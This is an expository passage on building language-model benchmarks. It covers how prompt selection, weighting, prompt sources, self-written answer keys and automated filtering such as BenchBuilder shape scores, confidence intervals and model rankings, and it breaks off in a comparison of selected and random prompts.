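# Benchmark construction for language models: how the choice of prompts shapes coverage and discrimination

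## What choosing the questions does to a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers and outside testers run a model on every question, grade its answers and report the average, usually as a percentage. Most public comparisons between models use these percentages. The score depends on both the model's capability and which questions the benchmark's builders kept, and the choice of questions can reverse the order of two models.

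### From a domain to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They treat a benchmark as a task plus a metric, which together stand in for an ability that nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

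Benchmark builders start from a target domain, the range of tasks they want to draw conclusions about, and gather a pool of all the candidate items. An item is one question or task plus whatever a grader needs to mark it, usually including an answer key (the answer that graders treat as correct). The prompt is the part of the item that the model receives as text. The builders then keep some items and discard the rest. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the score is the average over the kept items.

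The items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set that the builders could have used, as Bean and colleagues point out in their review. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for even part of their items, while 46.2% picked at least some items by applying rules to a larger set, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever datasets were easy to get. The review gives the example of AIME, a US mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems also reuses those numbers, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model solves problems with awkward ones.

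Coverage is how much of the target domain the items test, and in what proportions. A benchmark made entirely of Python bug fixes covers software work poorly, however many fixes it contains.

A question's difficulty is how rarely a stated group of models solves it. The group must be stated because the same question can be hard for one group and easy for another. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, describes estimates of question difficulty for 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Those estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged their own questions.

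Discrimination is how well an item or a whole benchmark separates better models from worse ones. An item has no discrimination if every model solves it or every model fails it.

### How far to trust a gap between two scores

Suppose one model scores 84% and another 80%. With a different draw of questions from the same source, the gap might have been larger, or the second model might have scored higher. A confidence interval is a range around a score that accounts for this chance variation. If builders drew many sets of questions and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true average over the population of such questions.

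Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. For items marked right or wrong, with $s$ the score as a fraction and $n$ the number of items, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval runs from $1.96$ standard errors below the score to $1.96$ above it. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

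Miller illustrates this with two invented models on real benchmarks. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 questions, which gives an interval of about ±6 points. MATH has 5,000 questions, which gives about ±1.4. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question narrows the interval, since an unusually easy draw helps both. Even then, a 3.1-point lead on HumanEval has an interval from 1.0 points behind to 7.2 ahead, so it could easily be noise. A 2.5-point lead on MATH has an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the smaller lead is better established. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

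All of this assumes that the items are a random sample from the population of interest. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for randomness in which questions were selected, so two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. But even the wider intervals account only for chance. If the builders filtered the pool, the "similar questions" are those that would have passed the same filter, and no confidence interval computed from the scores can measure how much they differ from the target domain.

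### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. This has happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, on which several leading models have scored above 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though developers can have other reasons for leaving a benchmark out. Much harder tests are now saturated too. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments.

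In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how close together the top five models score on 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first and fifth model by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, then computed a saturation index, $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the gap vanishes. They counted saturation as high when the index was at least 0.7, meaning a gap below about 0.6 standard errors. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

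The count of 29 depends partly on how the index treats benchmark size. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so a 10,000-item benchmark is treated as having the standard error of a 100-item one. When they used the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although most moved to a neighbouring band and the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also measures only how closely models' scores bunch together. Scores can bunch at a low level, which the paper calls stagnation, and a new kind of model may later score well above the rest.

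A near-perfect score is ambiguous. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, Wright recalls from school that 100 percent could mean the pupils were smart, "Or it might mean the test was easy." Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can mean models have mastered a task, if the benchmark was a valid test of it. But a test that all the newest models pass is of little use for comparing them, so builders look for harder questions, which changes the mix of tasks the score covers.

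### The score as a weighted average

Sort the items of a benchmark into kinds of task. Let $w_k$ be the share of items that are of kind $k$, and let $p_k$ be the model's success rate on that kind. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

The model determines the success rates, but the benchmark's builders set the weights whenever they decide which items to keep, even if they don't think of it as weighting.

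Suppose 80% of the real tasks in a domain are routine and 20% are hard. Model A solves 95% of the routine tasks and 40% of the hard ones, while Model B solves 85% and 60%. On a benchmark with the natural mix, A scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%, and B scores 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80%. If the builders filter the pool until 10% of the items are routine and 90% are hard, A scores 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 40 = 45.5%, and B scores 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 60 = 62.5%.

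| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Score, natural mix (80/20) | Score, filtered mix (10/90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 45.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 60% | 80% | 62.5% |

A has gone from leading B by 4 points to trailing it by 17, though neither model has changed. A leads only when routine tasks make up more than two thirds of the items.

Builders can produce the filtered benchmark by starting with 1,000 tasks in the natural mix and keeping all 200 hard tasks and about 22 of the 800 routine ones. Collecting more items in the same way would make A's score more precise, but it would not correct the gap between that score and A's success rate in the domain. With 5,000 items, the score would be 45.5%, give or take 1.4 points.

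An analyst who knows both sets of weights can undo the filter by averaging each model's success rates on the different kinds of task, weighted by the domain's own shares. Often, though, nobody knows those shares. The result is also imprecise here, because with only 22 routine items left, the interval around A's 95% is roughly ±9 points, and that estimate gets 80% of the weight. The correction also assumes that the surviving routine items are typical, which fails under adversarial selection, where builders keep items because one or more chosen models get them wrong.

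Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested how much the weighting of prompts matters on real data. They note that a plain average gives every prompt equal weight, which makes sense if the prompts are representative of a distribution the user cares about. Usually no one has specified that distribution. In their toy example, 7 of the 12 prompts are mathematical, so the model that is best at mathematics ranks first until one adjusts the weights.

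The experiment used four established benchmarks, covering logical inference between sentences, common sense and news summaries, with between 8 and 14 models on each. It first tested whether models tend to succeed and fail on the same groups of prompts, by comparing each model's results with the same results shuffled across prompts. The groupings were stronger than chance would produce. The prompts were then reweighted in several ways, for instance by keeping one representative from each group. Scores moved by as much as 10%, and a model's rank by as much as 5 places out of 14. The experiment is good evidence that rankings can depend on how prompts are weighted, but it doesn't show which ranking is right for a given use, because the weights came from statistical patterns and not from a record of what users ask.

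### Ranking models and estimating competence

People use benchmark scores both to rank models and to estimate how much of a domain a model can handle. Educational testing has distinguished these uses since the 1960s. A norm-referenced reading compares a score with those of other test takers, while a criterion-referenced reading compares it with a defined domain. In *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), the testing specialist James Popham traces the distinction to the psychologist Robert Glaser, who had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War. The military had limited places to fill, so it needed to compare each trainee with earlier ones. Glaser later worked on teaching methods that brought nearly every student close to full marks, and comparisons between students no longer meant much. He proposed comparing each student with a defined body of knowledge instead. Popham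 insists that the labels describe how a score is read, not the test itself, because the same result can be read both ways.

Even so, a set of items can suit one reading of a score much better than the other. Popham's example is a year's spelling list of 250 hard words. Suppose one student can spell 225 of them, or 90%, and everyone in the class can spell the same 150. Someone who only wants to rank the class can drop those 150 words, because they add the same amount to everyone's total. The students stay in the same order, and the test is less than half as long. But the student now scores 75 out of 100, which is 15 percentage points below the share of the full list they can spell.

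The ranking stayed the same there because everyone passed the deleted items. In the example of models A and B, the filter removed routine tasks on which the two differed (A failed 5% of them and B failed 15%), so both the scores and the ranking changed. B does lead on the filtered set, but that set is mostly hard tasks, so the relevance of its lead depends on what someone wants the models for.

People who build tests for ranking drop the items that everyone passes and, according to Patten, favour items that about half of the test takers answer correctly in tryouts. They do this because $s(1-s)$, the term in the standard error formula for the spread of results on a single item, is largest when $s$ is one half. A typical test taker scores around 50% on a test made of such items, whether that person knows a tenth of the subject or nearly all of it.

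To estimate competence in a domain, a benchmark needs items in the same proportions as the domain, including those that every model gets right. This makes it inefficient for ranking models. If all models pass the same 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, only the other 100 can distinguish between them. Lord (1977), in *Some item analysis and test theory*, found a related trade-off between designs for school tests. Computer-generated repeatable tests were better than conventional tests for estimating a group's average ability, but worse for estimating differences between individuals.

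Representative items are also harder to obtain than discriminating ones. Linn (1980), in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, argued that any absolute reading of a score requires a clearly specified domain and items that represent it, and that complete specifications were scarce outside narrow skills such as arithmetic. Even a perfect random sample shows only that the test taker would probably answer a percentage of the domain's items within some range correctly under identical conditions. Claims about what someone is *able* to do need further evidence. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) nevertheless urges AI researchers to move toward criterion-referenced measures, arguing that leading models are so expensive to train and few in number that it is unclear whether they form a population that supports inferences. It concedes that such measures require a much better understanding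 of the property being measured.

Different decisions require different information from these scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists procurement among the decisions that evaluations inform. A company choosing between A and B needs a ranking on its own mix of work, and should buy A if that mix is 80% routine. To decide whether to let a model work unsupervised, a company needs to know how high the score is, and 84% and 45.5% would probably lead it to different answers.

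Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks also steer research by helping determine which improvements count as useful. Suppose a developer finds a change that raises the success rate on hard tasks by 2 points and lowers it on routine tasks by 10. The score on the filtered benchmark rises by 0.8 points, so the developer keeps the change, even though the score on the natural mix would fall by 7.6 points.

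In safety assessment, the level usually matters most. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. Knowing that a model came third is little help in making that judgment. If the domain in the example were a set of dangerous tasks, an assessor with only the filtered benchmark would see model A fail more than half the items, even though A can do 84% of the domain.

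## Deciding what to measure and where the prompts come from

Before builders filter a pool of prompts, they decide which tasks the score should describe and where to get the prompts. Both decisions change the weights in the score, just as filtering does.

### Stating the target domain

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure. Nearly half of those definitions are contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Most also combine several abilities. For example, "agentic capabilities" can include both working out what a user wants and producing output in a required format. If the builders don't decide how much each ability should count, its weight will depend on which prompts they happen to find.

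A useful definition of what a benchmark measures lets builders decide which prompts to reject. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) was built to measure competence in Japanese finance. It includes only exams that cover a core area of Japanese financial practice, have published questions and answer keys, and have a 2026 edition. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.6% on it, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model tested (one whose parameters anyone can download), scored 83.4%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, so which model is better depends on the domain.

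Builders can also start from records of what people do. *DevBench* (2026) takes its task categories and scenario types from over a billion interactions by software developers, but language models write the code items.

Only a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review take their items from a single source. Of all the benchmarks reviewed, 43.3% include items written by hand, 42.6% reuse older benchmarks, 38.2% draw on exams or other existing material, and 31.2% include items generated by language models. Reusing an older benchmark takes little effort, but it carries over any gaps in what that benchmark covers.

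### Exams

JFinBench has 321 questions from six certification exams: 93 from accountancy, 66 from bank-counter services, 65 from financial planning, 40 from tax, and 33 and 24 from two bookkeeping exams. The overall score weights each exam equally, so a question from the smaller bookkeeping exam counts nearly four times as much as one from the accountancy exam.

Exams are attractive because specialists have already written the questions and answer keys. Sugiura and colleagues had a coding agent convert the exam papers into test items, and one author compared every item with the original page, which took about 12 hours. New editions also appear regularly, so builders can use questions that models can't have seen in training.

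The drawback is that exam boards write for human candidates, who have to answer from memory. Most errors in JFinBench came from missing knowledge, and calculation errors were rare. When the models could use a terminal and the web, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro shrank from 12 points to about 4. Much of the original gap therefore came from knowledge of facts that a working accountant could look up. Exam questions also usually supply the relevant details of the case, many of which a real client may leave out.

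### Hired experts

Experts can write questions whose answers are hard to find online. GPQA, the larger set that includes the GPQA-Diamond questions, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had doctorates in those fields or were working toward them wrote the questions, and other specialists then attempted them to check the answer key. Expert-written questions are expensive because each one takes several specialists' time.

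People who write such questions pick topics they know well and can turn into a hard question with one defensible answer, so the questions aren't a random sample of the science. They over-represent intricate problems with clean solutions and leave out most of what scientists do, such as choosing an experiment or working out why one failed. Humanity's Last Exam is skewed further toward hard questions because its writers had to produce ones that existing models got wrong. Experts can also turn their own work into test tasks, as they did for GDPval.

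### Public records

SWE-bench takes 2,294 reported problems from the history of 12 public Python repositories and pairs each with the code change that fixed it. A program grades each attempt by running the project's tests. Developers produced both the problems and the solutions in the course of their jobs, so nobody had to write questions for the benchmark. But a problem can enter the benchmark only if someone fixed it and a test can confirm the fix. This favours well-maintained open-source projects and leaves out private company code, unresolved problems and arguments about what to build.

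Prompts can also come from ordinary web pages. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) extracted 351,162 sets of step-by-step instructions from 980,000 pages of tutorials. The model calls cost $5,717, or less than two cents per set. They then built a 7,000-item benchmark from 500 sets in each of 14 topics, so religion counts as much as food or health. This gives broad coverage, but the builders chose the proportions, which don't reflect how often people need each kind of help.

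Web pages can be wrong, so Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether each set of reference steps would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6%. Models may also have been trained on the same pages, but this seems to raise scores only slightly, at least for instructions. When the team deliberately put large amounts of the test material into a 7-billion-parameter model's training, its score rose by only 3 points.

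### Logs of user requests

A benchmark of what people ask chatbots can draw its prompts from logs of real requests, but each log covers only a particular group of people using a particular service.

WildChat contains transcripts from people who shared them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The dataset's first release has about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from the website of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from different models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer product and found that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work.

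Chang and colleagues applied the ChatGPT study's categories to both public logs, which makes the three unusually easy to compare. These are some of the 23 categories, as percentages of conversations:

| Type of request | ChatGPT | Chatbot Arena | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Editing or critiquing supplied text | 10.6 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
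| How-to advice | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Computer programming | 4.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Writing fiction | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Data analysis | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Asking about the model | 0.4 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

About 32% of the conversations in either public log would have to change category to match ChatGPT's mix across all 23 categories. The two logs differ from each other by about 26% on the same measure. A benchmark drawn at random from the Arena log would give programming three times the weight it has in ChatGPT use, fiction five times, and health about a quarter of its weight there.

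Claude's users differ again. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) puts computer and mathematical occupations at roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of US jobs. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) gives 35% for conversations on Claude.ai. These figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2%, because Anthropic matches conversations to the tasks of occupations. The June report also sorts chats and Cowork agent sessions by what they produce: explanations make up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and technical work about a sixth. These percentages exclude Claude Code, where people do much of their programming.

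Even for one log, the mix depends on how researchers count. Estimates of the programming share of WildChat include:

- 6.7% of a random sample of 1,000 prompts, according to the figures that *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites
- 8.8% of conversations in Chang and colleagues' classification
- 14.5% of conversations by low-activity users, in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026)
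- 18.4% of conversations if any that contain code count, in *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025)

Some of this spread comes from different releases of WildChat, but estimates for Chatbot Arena also differ. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports that most questions concerned coding and software, while Chang and colleagues put programming at 13.2%. The 2023 analysis grouped prompts from English conversations by similarity, after removing very short and very long ones, and the paper warns that the result might not reflect real-world use.

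A few heavy users can also dominate a log. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), story generation was the most common task in a plain random sample of WildChat conversations, but explanation came first once the researchers controlled for IP address. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide whether to sample conversations or people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that the mix of topics in WildChat was closer to that of Microsoft Bing Copilot's most active users than to that of its occasional users.

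Usage also varies over time, so a log from a single week can easily miss or exaggerate some topics. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May.

Collecting logged prompts takes little work for whoever holds the log, but grading the answers can take a lot. Users don't supply an answer key, so builders need people or a model judge (a language model that grades answers) to assess them. Builders also tend to keep only part of the log. *WildSEEK* (2026) combines four logs and keeps 3,077 information-seeking queries, leaving out coding and requests to create or transform content, so its scores describe only that slice of what users want. Other builders select prompts from the log with software, such as the BenchBuilder pipeline.

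### Questions written by a language model

A model can write thousands of questions on any topic, in whatever proportions the builders request. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 items on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The models worked from summaries of existing benchmarks, so their questions had any gaps in coverage that those benchmarks had.

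Such items are quick to write but can be slow to check. Zheng and colleagues discarded items that were ambiguous, wrongly keyed or otherwise unusable, from 3.5% of those written by GPT-5-mini to 14.1% of those written by Qwen3-Next. When more of a model's items were discarded, the remaining ones also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of about −0.62). Error rates can be far higher on harder material. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) reports that people had to correct 60.9% of the question-answer pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced for a benchmark of counting and listing things in long videos.

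### Does a model do better on its own questions?

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a mathematics benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, and then take all of them. Because the benchmarks differed in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the seven models' average on that benchmark. On average, this ratio was higher on a model's own benchmark than on an established one written by people, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scores 60%, an advantage of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points.

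They also tried to find the cause by changing one ingredient at a time:

| What the model supplied | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

So most of the favouritism came from wrong answers in the key. If a model makes a mistake when writing the key and repeats it when taking the test, it earns a mark, while a model that answers correctly loses one. The figures for the choice of questions are less certain, because another model, o3-mini, reworded and answered the questions in place of people.

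A model that writes the test material can gain a second advantage by also grading the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation into English from four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model then graded all three models' translations of the texts it had written, and each ranked itself first. On average, a model ranked itself 0.26 to 0.55 places higher than the other two models ranked it. When an independent metric graded the translations, the advantage from writing the texts alone was 0.09 to 0.24 places.

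The effect mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English. Xu and colleagues think that a model that is weak in a language falls back on repetitive patterns that it handles better than its rivals do. They describe the favouritism as near zero for chatbot prompts in English and Korean, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than its rivals ranked it.

Tests from 2026 mostly find that models gain little, on average, on tasks written by their own family. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require an agent to use external tools. Models from several families wrote the tasks, and a program checked whether each agent had produced the required effects. The average advantage on own-family tasks was 0.5 points. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest, which lifted it from third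 place to second. Removing every model's own-family tasks barely changed the rest of the ranking. Builders who use model-written items should probably always repeat the ranking without own-family tasks, since this is easy to do.

Zheng and colleagues also found that family effects were typically modest. DevBench found no systematic favouritism across 684 candidate items from each of three models, and *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports an average advantage of about zero for all four families it tested. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, did find a preference for the model that generated the conversations. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator moved that preference to Claude but didn't materially change how the other judges ranked.

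Some of these null results are weak evidence. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of software version rules, reports no statistically significant advantage for models on questions written by their own family, but each family wrote only 60 of the items. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions than on other models' questions, and the reported p-value of about 0.10 implies an interval of roughly ±12 points around that gap. A test this small could easily miss a real advantage of several points.

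Together, these experiments suggest that the main danger is letting one model write the answer key or grade the answers. They differ in too many other ways to establish this firmly, and GLM-5.1's result shows that a particular model can still have a large advantage even with an independent check.

### What the demand for a checkable answer leaves out

Wherever the prompts come from, builders usually want answers they can grade easily and consistently. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 40.7% use nothing else. Exact matching works for a number or a multiple-choice answer but not for a letter to a landlord or career advice, so builders who rely on it exclude such tasks before they filter any questions.

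Many real queries are open-ended. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sorted queries from WildChat into 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended ones, so about 75% were open-ended. The closed-ended group also includes tightly specified writing tasks. The researchers had already filtered the queries, so the share in the whole log may differ, but short-answer questions seem unlikely to represent most of what those users wanted.

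Chang and colleagues documented unusually well how filtering narrowed their set of instructions. They removed creative tasks, because success depends on taste, and tasks that involve clicking through a website or app, because they couldn't verify the steps without running them. They also removed instructions tied to a particular company or product, partly because the right answer changes over time. In a sample of 140,000 tutorial pages, 70% yielded usable instructions before this filtering and 24% after it. Part of that drop came from removing nonsensical instructions and pure calculation rather than from the need to check answers.

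Chang and colleagues also rewrote the surviving tasks, making each goal as specific as possible and listing the materials, so that fewer answers would count as valid. One item asks for spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze, made in a Crock Pot from listed ingredients. Someone who wanted candied nuts would more likely just ask how to make them, and would also need help choosing a method.

JFinBench shows roughly how this can affect scores. Its tax exam consists entirely of essays and long answer forms, and it is by far the hardest of the six exams for most of the models. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4% on it and at least 97% on each of the others, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48.1% on it and at least 84% on each of the others. If the builders had left out the tax exam because it is awkward to grade, Claude Fable 5's average would have risen from 95.8% to 99.0%, and its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would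 have fallen from 12.4 points to 8.5. The format may not explain the whole difference, since tax law may be harder for models than bookkeeping.

When the answer format excludes a kind of task, reweighting can't correct for the omission, because there is no success rate on that task to reweight.

Builders can keep open-ended tasks if they accept less reliable grading. Sugiura and colleagues had a model judge compare each essay with the key points in the official answer. Chang and colleagues trained a small model to look for any mistake that would stop the instructions from working, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.5% of the time. An exact-match grader would be more consistent, but it couldn't grade those tasks.

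## Selecting prompts automatically from a large pool

Many prompts in a log of real requests are greetings or simple questions that do little to separate models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) describes BenchBuilder, a pipeline that uses language models and clustering software to pick out a few hundred harder prompts. Its main attraction is its low cost. Running it on 200,000 prompts cost about $500, while the expert-written questions in the GPQA benchmark cost more than $120,000.

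### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues used BenchBuilder to make a benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto, in five steps:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and anything not in English.
2. An embedding model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts of similar meaning. Clustering software used these to sort the prompts into about 4,000 topics.
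3. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities and gave it one point for each, so scores ran from 0 to 7.
4. The team discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic whose prompts averaged below 5. More than 500 topics survived.
5. They picked 250 of those topics at random and drew two prompts from each.

In its announcement of the benchmark, Arena, which runs the website, gives a stricter cut-off for topics, an average of at least 6.

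To show how common each quality is, Li and colleagues had a cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, label 75,000 Arena prompts:

| Quality | What the prompt must ask for | Share of Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A well-defined output, without ambiguity | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Several components or levels of depth | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Analysing a problem and working out a solution | 34.9% |
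| Creativity | A creative approach | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | A precise, technically correct answer | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | Something with a practical use | 87.9% |

Only 17.9% of the prompts had six or more of these qualities. A prompt can lack at most one and still pass. A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane passes because it lacks only creativity, while "Who was the president of the US in 1975" has four qualities and fails. Even a demanding question about presidents would fail if the software put it in the same topic, because prompts in that topic average 3.2 qualities.

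The filter also removes prompts that are not trivial. People have a real need for help with a tactful email or advice about a quarrel, and models can respond well or badly. But most of these requests would probably fail the filter because they call for little specialist knowledge or technical accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts agreed with the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time. This shows that different models apply the criteria similarly, but not that the criteria find good test questions. There is some direct evidence that they do. The team drew 50 prompts at each score and compared the answers of a stronger and a weaker model. In all three pairs of models they tried, the stronger model's lead tended to grow with the score.

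Drawing two prompts from each chosen topic gives every one 0.4% of the benchmark, whether users asked about it 20 times or 2,000 times, so the proportions don't reflect demand, as in How2Everything. A subject's weight also depends on how finely the clustering divides it. If programming splits into 60 of the chosen topics and cooking into 3, programming gets 20 times the weight, however many people asked about each. An analyst who knows the size of each topic could reweight the prompts, but reweighting can't restore the seven in eight topics that the cut-offs removed.

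### Measuring separability and agreement

For each prompt, a judge model, GPT-4-Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from their wins and losses, then turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate against the baseline. Testing one model costs about $20.

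Li and colleagues wanted the benchmark to separate models and to rank them as people would. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. The team computed the intervals by bootstrapping, resampling the judgments with replacement 100 times and recording how much each score moved. Requiring no overlap is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference. If two scores have equal standard errors, they must lie about 3.9 standard errors apart, rather than about 2.8. Separability also depends on which models are compared, since models of widely varying ability are easier to separate than closely matched ones.

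A benchmark can separate two models confidently and still put them in the wrong order. Confidence agreement therefore compares the benchmark with a reference ranking, here the one from Arena's human votes. A pair that both rankings separate counts as +1 if they agree on the order and −1 if they disagree, and a pair that the benchmark can't separate counts as 0. The paper describes the score as an average over all pairs, but its figures only fit the definition in Arena's announcement, which leaves out pairs that the reference can't separate.

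The pair-rank Brier score also takes into account how confident the benchmark is about each pair:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat{P}_{ij} - O_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\hat{P}_{ij}$ is the probability, estimated from the bootstrapped scores, that model $i$ is worse than model $j$. $O_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ is worse in the reference ranking and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. A benchmark that gives 90% to the correct order has a squared error of 0.01 on that pair, and one that gives it 60% has an error of 0.16. If the order they favor is wrong, the errors are 0.81 and 0.36. A benchmark that gives 50% on every pair scores 0.25.

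The original comparison used 20 models that were on Arena in April 2024:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 800 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 91.9% | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.6% | 89.9% | 0.09 |

Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are but doesn't account for uncertainty. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, ranked the models in roughly the right order but separated only 43 of the 190 pairs of models, while Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166.

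These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and even for 2024 they are weak evidence about the filter, because the benchmarks also differed in size and scoring. AlpacaEval, whose prompts didn't go through BenchBuilder, separated 158 pairs, only 8 fewer than Arena-Hard-Auto.

### Selected prompts against random ones

A better test of the filter holds the source, the number of prompts and the judge constant. Li and colleagues ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 WildChat prompts and took two prompts from each of the 125 highest-scoring topics. They compared the resulting benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto, with 250 random WildChat prompts. They also compared Arena-Hard-Auto with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts, this time judging each answer in only one order.

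| Prompts | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Arena, selected | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Arena, first random set | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Arena, second random set | 76.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% |

The gain in separability on WildChat appears to be only five pairs of models. The percentages are consistent with a test of ten models, which form 45 pairs, with the selected prompts separating 39 pairs and the random prompts 34.

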